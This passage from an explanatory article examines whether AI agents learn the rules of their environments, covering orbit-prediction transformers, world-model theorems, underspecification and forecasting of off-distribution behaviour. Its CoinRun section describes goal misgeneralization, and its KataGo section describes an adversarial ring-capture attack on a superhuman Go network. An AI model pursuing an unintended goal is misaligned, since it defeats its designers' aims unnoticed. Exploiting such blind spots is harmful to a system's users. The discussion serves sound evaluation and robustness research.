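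Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

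That comparison favours the simple method because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit in these simulations, so the network could hardly infer the mass from positions. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still failed.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network was not applying Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had a separate law for each sample. If the network's predictions are poor, a formula search will partly fit their errors, which differ from sample to sample.

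Failing this kind of test does not prove that a model hasn't learned the law either, because the model may have learned it but fail to identify that it applies to a new task. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and 2% of the force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although all three had trained on large amounts of text about physics.

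### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own, initially random code. The network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and did so only roughly. In the codes it learned, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds.

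Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves as inputs and added noise to past positions in training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws imply approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the acceleration, but too few to fit an ellipse by geometry alone.

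In the network given two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from the activations with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. In the network given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. This network also predicted orbits more accurately, so an evaluator who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one that fits ellipses.

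The reply shows that the failure is not inherent in transformers or in learning by prediction. It also suggests that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may have learned a different regularity that is true of every orbit in its training data. The difference would matter if, say, a second star disturbed the planet, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse but the law of gravitation would still hold.

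The original result still stands for the network that Vafa and colleagues tested, and near-perfect predictions are not enough to determine which regularity a network has learned. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks. Their linear probes show that the force can be read from a network, but not that the network would apply it to a new task. Their problem was also easier, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. In the original data the star's mass varied, so a network that saw only two positions could not have predicted the next one accurately. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star.

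Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to repeating the force test with different training. They fine-tuned networks of about the original size on 25 force values per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones (1 is perfect). An ordinary network scored 0.34. One that was given positions relative to the star and also trained on how its own representation changed over time scored 0.54. Both scores are low, given that the force always points towards the star, whatever the masses. Each score comes from a single pretraining run.

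### The same state in other variables

The main weakness of the inductive bias probe is that the evaluator has to postulate a world model, and the network may have learned an equivalent one using different variables. Vafa and colleagues answer that their scores depend only on which sequences lead to the same state. A network that represents Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" groups games the same way as one that represents them as black and white, so it can score just as well.

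This answer works for R-IB and D-IB, but not for the orbit experiment. That experiment's datasets were linear functions of Newton's variables, which include position and velocity. A network could instead represent the ellipse, the planet's place on it, its direction of travel and the masses. These variables contain the same information, but a simple function of velocity is a complicated function of them, so the network might not learn it from 100 examples. A poor score therefore shows that the network does not generalise easily in Newton's variables, but it may still have an equivalent description.

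Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing several candidates, as Vafa and colleagues did with boards and legal moves. For orbits, evaluators could add tasks that are simple in Kepler's variables, such as predicting the length of the ellipse. A network that learned those tasks from a few examples but failed to learn forces would probably be relying on the shape of the orbit. The right candidate may still be missing from the list, and Vafa and colleagues leave finding it automatically to future work.

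## When success does imply knowledge of the rules

Success can imply knowledge of the rules if an agent succeeds at enough different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that when an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. By contrast, near-perfect predictions of orbits did not show which law a network had learned, and a perfect score in the lever corridor does not show that an agent knows what the lever does.

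### Failure rate and goal depth

The theorem covers agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. For the simplest goals, the agent has to reach a state, or take an action there, immediately, on the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into chains of goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and into either-or goals that it can achieve by completing any one of several chains. The goal depth n is the number of simple goals in the longest chain.

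The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time.

The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to see the current state. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The lever corridor breaks this last condition because nothing closes the door again. We can fix this by having the exit return the agent to cell 4 and close the door. We can also make the lever work only half the time, so that the evaluator has a probability to recover.

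### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible outcomes. In the corridor, the evaluator could set this goal:

- go left first, then make 25 pulls in cell 1 with the door closed, at most k of which open it; or
- go right first, then make 25 such pulls, more than k of which open the door.

The agent can't influence how many pulls work, so its best strategy is to choose the likelier outcome, and its first step shows which one it chose. The evaluator repeats the question with increasing values of k and notes where the agent switches from right to left.

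| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | First step if δ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | right |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 14 | 79% | 21% | left |

When k is 11, an agent with a δ of 0.1 can't go left, because it would succeed only 35% of the time and needs to succeed at least 59%. By the same reasoning, it has to go left when k is 13. It therefore switches to going left when k is 12 or 13, and dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52 for the lever's true probability of 0.5.

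### The error bound

For a transition with true probability p and estimate p̂, Theorem 1 gives

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each pull adds two simple goals to the chain, one for the pull and one for its outcome, and the first step adds another, so the goal with 25 pulls has a depth of 51. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The actual error in the example is only 0.02 because the bound has to cover less favourable cases.

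The table shows how the bound changes for the same lever.

| Failure rate δ | n = 51 | n = 201 | n = 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.032 |

Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the error. Even an agent with only a tenth of the possible success rate reveals the probability quite precisely if it achieves that rate on very deep goals.

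Rare events are an exception. If the lever worked only 1% of the time, the bound at a depth of 51 and a δ of 0.1 would be 0.021, which is larger than the probability itself. Such an agent might not have learned that the lever ever works. For transitions that always or never happen, the bound is zero.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be good at every possible goal. For each transition, Richens and colleagues use about one goal per value of k. The corridor has 12 states and three actions, so there are 12 × 3 × 12 = 432 possible transitions and, with 25 pulls, about 10,800 goals. If the evaluator finds the switching point by repeatedly halving the range, about five questions per transition are enough.

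These goals are much like environment queries, since an agent that does well on them has in effect answered a question about every transition. The theorem is therefore less surprising than its title suggests, but it does show that success is evidence of knowing the rules when the goals in effect test every transition.

### Agents that broke the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, in which agents chose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and five actions. Ten agents learned from each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

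Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents with enough experience. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with the shallowest goals and 0.031 with the deepest. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error never fell below 0.155.

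The remaining error probably came mostly from what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent would try each action in each state about 100 times. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

However, all of these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but it provides no evidence that agents trained in other ways have such a model.

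### Why one task is not enough

Theorem 2 concerns agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve on the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If its goal is to open the door from cell 1, it should pull the lever whether that works every time or one time in a hundred. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. Their argument uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

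An agent with one long-term goal may reveal little more. In the original corridor, the replayer and the cue follower both reach the exit optimally from cell 4. They would fail if the goal were to stand in cell 6 with the door closed, even though this takes only two steps. Changing the goal can therefore expose an agent that has memorised a solution, even if the environment stays the same.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem for agents that do well on average across the diagnostic goals, including agents that choose partly at random. This requirement is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker. In Theorem 1, deeper goals eventually remove the error for any δ below 1. In Nayebi's version, if the average failure rate is 0.1, the guarantee still allows an average error above 0.1, however deep the goals are.

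An agent can also do well on average without knowing a particular rule. The corridor has 36 combinations of state and action. An agent with a false belief about what happens when it pulls in cell 3 could fail every goal that tests this combination and still have an average failure rate below 3%.

### Robustness and causal models

Even an agent that met the conditions of Theorem 1 in the training corridor might believe that the door opens because the lever is red. The lever never changes colour there, so this belief gives the same transition probabilities as the correct one. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

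In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep making good decisions after distribution shifts, which are changes in how the environment produces the situations an agent meets. They proved that if an agent does this for a large enough set of shifts, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact if the decisions are optimal, and if they fall slightly short of optimal, its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions after such shifts.

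A causal model contains information that a transition model may lack. For example, a lamp in the corridor might be on whenever the door is open. When a pull works, the door opens and the lamp lights in the same step. The lever might open the door, which switches on the lamp, or it might switch on the lamp, which triggers a light sensor that opens the door. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent could achieve every goal without knowing which is true. But if someone removed the bulb, the door would still open in the first arrangement but not in the second.

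Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. A transition model contains some causal information, because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Nayebi adds that the model generally doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if a gentle pull and a hard pull each work half the time, the model doesn't show whether a hard pull would have worked on an occasion when a gentle one failed.

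Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. The original proof covers only decisions that, like the doctor's assessment of a patient, don't change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do change it, such as a robot in a factory.

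The theorem supports the logic of transfer tests, since repainting the lever is also a shift. But the proof requires good decisions after changes to every variable that affects the outcome, and after mixtures of those changes. An agent that passes a few transfer tests has shown robustness to only a few of those changes. It may have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't identify which part. The result also fails in some finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average, the best decision stays the same, so the agent's decisions give no evidence of what it has learned about that variable.

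### Hidden states and random choices

Most real environments hide part of their state, and many agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to both cases. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof needs δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its first step, and then pursued the corresponding outcome as well as possible, would always achieve at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

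The extension to hidden states is less useful than it sounds, as Cifuentes explains. It defines the goals in terms of states that the agent may be unable to see, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After its first choice, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden transitions.

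In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a more modest result. If the evaluator can reset the environment and recreate the same history many times, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

### The cost of checking the premise

To apply Theorem 1, an evaluator would first have to establish the agent's failure rate. This requires knowing how often the best possible agent would succeed, which for these goals depends on the transition probabilities that the method is meant to recover. Richens and colleagues could calculate failure rates because they had built the environment. An evaluator who already knows the transition probabilities could compare the agent's choices with them directly.

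Another difficulty is that the method for extracting a causal model assumes unlimited, exact queries to the agent's policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes this assumption and lists recovery from limited data as an open problem.

The method may be more practical for finding out what an agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, even if that model is wrong, as long as the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. The evaluator could then compare the model with the real environment and look for false rules. Poor planning by the agent could still distort the result.

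### A recoverable model and a model in use

Both theorems show that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues say that this does not prove the agent uses such a model to plan. An evaluator would need other evidence to find out, such as the effects of editing the network's activations.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2025 theorem for requiring competence on so many multi-step goals, and instead extracts models from the values that model-free agents store. The method searches for transition probabilities that would make the stored values consistent with one another. It needs access to those values, which contain more information than the policy alone.

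They trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The extracted models were highly accurate, even about the speed of the joints, which had never affected the reward. New policies trained entirely inside these models were nearly optimal at unfamiliar goals, such as reaching a certain speed. Across networks of different sizes, those that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

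If an agent stores values, even one goal can be enough to reveal the rules of a deterministic environment, provided that no two states have the same value. The original lever corridor meets this condition because its 12 states are all different distances from the exit. With a discount of 0.9, a stored value of 0.9⁹ can only belong to an action that leads to cell 3 with the door closed, the only state nine steps from the exit. If all the stored values were accurate, an evaluator could recover every rule in the corridor from them.

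The model-free learner from the revaluation test stores values of this kind, but it still walked left and pulled the lever after seeing that the door was already open.

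## What rule understanding predicts in new conditions, and what it does not

Evaluators usually want to know what an agent has learned so they can predict how it will act off-distribution, meaning in conditions that differ from those of its training and tests. Agents that act the same in every test can act differently off-distribution, as the model-free learner and the rule learner did after seeing the open door.

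### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 image classifier, changing only the random seed, and tested them on corrupted photographs.

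| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of the copies score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary photographs, but between about 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. The ordinary scores gave little help in choosing a copy for corrupted images, because their correlations with the scores on those images were too weak to distinguish from zero.

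D'Amour and colleagues also give an example in which the form of the rule is known but the values of its parameters are not. In a simple model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 a day, and it is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early cases equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and less than 5% in the second. To choose between them early on, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

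Language models may vary less across random seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models' predictions diverged early in training and then slowly converged again, while smaller models' predictions never reconverged. The models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence that they would agree in unusual conditions.

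### Rules, skills and goals

An agent can fail in new conditions because it has a rule wrong, as Opus did on the second level of ka59. It can also fail despite knowing the rules, because it lacks the skill to use them there or uses them skilfully toward the wrong goal.

When an agent fails at a new task, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks a skill or doesn't know a rule. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes agents that learned four types of household task in a text game by reinforcement learning. On two types left out of training, they succeeded 58.1% and 36.0% of the time, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for the same model without this training, so some of what they learned carried over. The success rates don't show whether the remaining failures came from not knowing how the objects worked or from planning badly.

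A wrong goal can be even harder to notice. Suppose a rule learner in the lever corridor pursues the right-hand end instead of the exit, which was in the same place during training. The evaluator moves the exit to cell 5, in front of the closed door. An agent that pursues the exit takes one step right. One that pursues the right-hand end walks left to the lever, pulls it, and reaches the exit on its way back, after eight actions. Both agents win within the 15-step limit, and both can answer every question about the lever and the door correctly. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model gives an agent enough information to make good decisions after a shift, but such a model doesn't determine which outcome the agent pursues.

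### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this kind of failure in CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to run and jump past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

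Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities but pursued a different goal from the one its designers had rewarded.

An ordinary score can fail to show whether an agent was trying to reach the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent crossing the level often touches the coin in passing. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

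When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But a little variation may not be enough in other environments. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area in the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

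A test of rule understanding alone would have missed the CoinRun failure, because the agent could have known how jumps, obstacles and enemies work and still run past the coin. A transfer test with new obstacles would also have missed it if the coin had stayed at the end of the level. To detect this kind of failure, the evaluator has to change something, such as the coin's position, that separates the intended goal from other goals that would have earned the same rewards in training.

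In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

An evaluator can also score an agent on the goal it seems to be pursuing, to check whether it has the wrong goal or has lost its abilities. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used this check and also included levels where the intended and suspected goals call for the same behaviour. If an agent does well on both measures but badly on the intended goal elsewhere, it more likely has the wrong goal.

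### The ring of stones in Go

KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, has the right goal and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Players in Go capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

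The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by playing Go well. But people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move.

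*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later KataGo network and two other defences. The table shows how often the best ring attack won against each.

| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
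| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so these figures do not rank the defences precisely, and the 72% comes from only 50 games.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might have encouraged it to learn such a method. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but the transformer lost to the same kind of attack. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that only plays itself may never explore positions that would expose the mistake.

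KataGo's search program applies the rule of capture exactly, but its network seems to lack a regularity that follows from that rule, about when a ring of stones is in danger. If so, training on some rings should not protect it from new ones, and this is largely what happened. To a human, the new attacks differed only subtly from the old ones and were no harder to stop.

We could also say that KataGo's knowledge is sound but has a gap. It plays very well in ordinary positions, a small amount of training stops any fixed attack, and deeper search helps. One new adversary beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, and in 4% when it searched 4,096.

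The two descriptions are compatible if we judge each rule separately. The repeated success of new attacks is good evidence that the networks had no general rule for rings, but little evidence about what else they knew. We should expect KataGo to win ordinary games but be vulnerable to an opponent who sets out to build a ring.

### Forecasting from rival accounts

Evaluators can make such forecasts more systematically:

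1. Write down each plausible account of what the agent learned, including its goal, and give each account a probability based on the tests so far.
2. Work out how likely each outcome in the new condition would be if that account were true.
3. Average these figures, weighting them by the probabilities of the accounts, and record the forecast before running the test.
4. Score the forecast, then use the result to update the probabilities.

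The CoinRun agent's behavior had at least three possible explanations. To distinguish between two of them, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so the agent could walk through it.

| Account | Coin moved to the middle | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues the coin | stops at the coin | goes to the coin |
| The agent pursues the end wall | runs to the end | stays at the wall |
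| The agent moves right | runs to the end | walks through |

The agent's network included a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall. Suppose that, after seeing the agent ignore the moved coin, an evaluator trusted the critic and gave the wall account a probability of 80% and the move-right account 20%. If the agent would walk through 5% of the time under the wall account and 95% of the time under the other, the forecast is

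0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23

The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. On the first trial, the 23% forecast would score (1 − 0.23)² = 0.59, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But that trial would raise the probability of the move-right account from 20% to 83%, so the next forecast would be much better.

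Sometimes two explanations of a model's success predict opposite results in new conditions. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could succeed in training either by learning an abstract rule or by learning which symbols usually play which role. The researchers then reversed the roles, so a model relying on the usual roles should fail and one using the rule should be unaffected. Models trained on only 100 symbols with completely fixed roles failed, while models trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded regardless of how fixed the roles had been. The same training task can therefore produce either result, depending on how varied its data are.

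### How well forecasts have done

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, forecast which goals agents would pursue. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, some of them with a second goal after the first. They then tested the agents with 276 pairs of objects. If each object has a value v to an agent, their model gives the probability that it reaches object a before object b as

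P(a) = exp(vₐ) / (1 + exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b))

where the 1 allows for the agent reaching neither.

Brown and Young estimated values from three-quarters of an agent's pairs and correctly predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the others, so earlier tests of an agent's choices were a good guide to its later ones. They also predicted the values from the agents' training histories alone, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the observed values. They calculated that correlation on the same data they used to fit the model, but a version fitted only to agents with one training goal also predicted the choices of agents with two.

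These regularities may not hold in other environments. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised more by shape than by colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predicted whether 15 language models would answer individual questions correctly. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and on how hard the answers were to guess. They then trained a predictor for each model from these ratings and compared it with predictors that used the question's text. The table shows the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing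 scores 0.5.

| Predictor | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast scores 0.5 here because every question gets the same forecast. The ratings did best under the larger shifts, but even they became less accurate there. The study covers question answering by models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about how well the method would work for agents that act over many steps.

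Two studies train predictors on how models behave. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) predicts how consistent a model's answers are and how they change when the question changes. Its predictor beat two leading language models on a held-out type of question from a familiar dataset, but adapting it to a new dataset took further training. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) predicts how often each of 100 models succeeds at household tasks, using the probability the model assigns to actions that other agents took. The way these probabilities varied across situations helped predict success, but their average did not. This was a mild shift, because the tasks were new but the environment was the same.

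None of these predictors used a test of rule understanding. *ANTE* (2026) provides more direct evidence that learning the effects of actions helps in other settings. It trained two coding agents in the same way, except that only one learned to anticipate what its actions would do. That agent scored 6.2 percentage points higher on average across 11 benchmarks outside the training setting, including mathematics and science. This shows that the training helped, but not that a test of rule knowledge could predict how well a particular agent will do.

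### When success is enough

Some evaluators don't need to know what an agent learned. As D'Amour and colleagues explain, a held-out score guarantees a model's average performance on future data from the same source. If an agent wins all of 1,000 episodes drawn at random from the conditions in which people will use it, we can be 95% confident that it will fail in fewer than about 0.3% of episodes under those conditions. This holds for a cue follower as well as a rule learner, so if a corridor's lever will always be red, its owner has little reason to run more tests.

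Go enthusiasts and professionals, for example, had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weakness before they did. An occasional bad analysis does a player little harm, and discovering the weakness took a lot of computing.

Relying on success is also easier to justify when failures do little harm and are easy to see. If an agent fails to open a door, someone can open it and repair the agent. But the CoinRun agent often collected the coin by accident, so its wrong goal would have been easy to miss in a list of wins and losses. And a guarantee about average performance offers little protection when an opponent can choose the conditions, as the Go adversary did.
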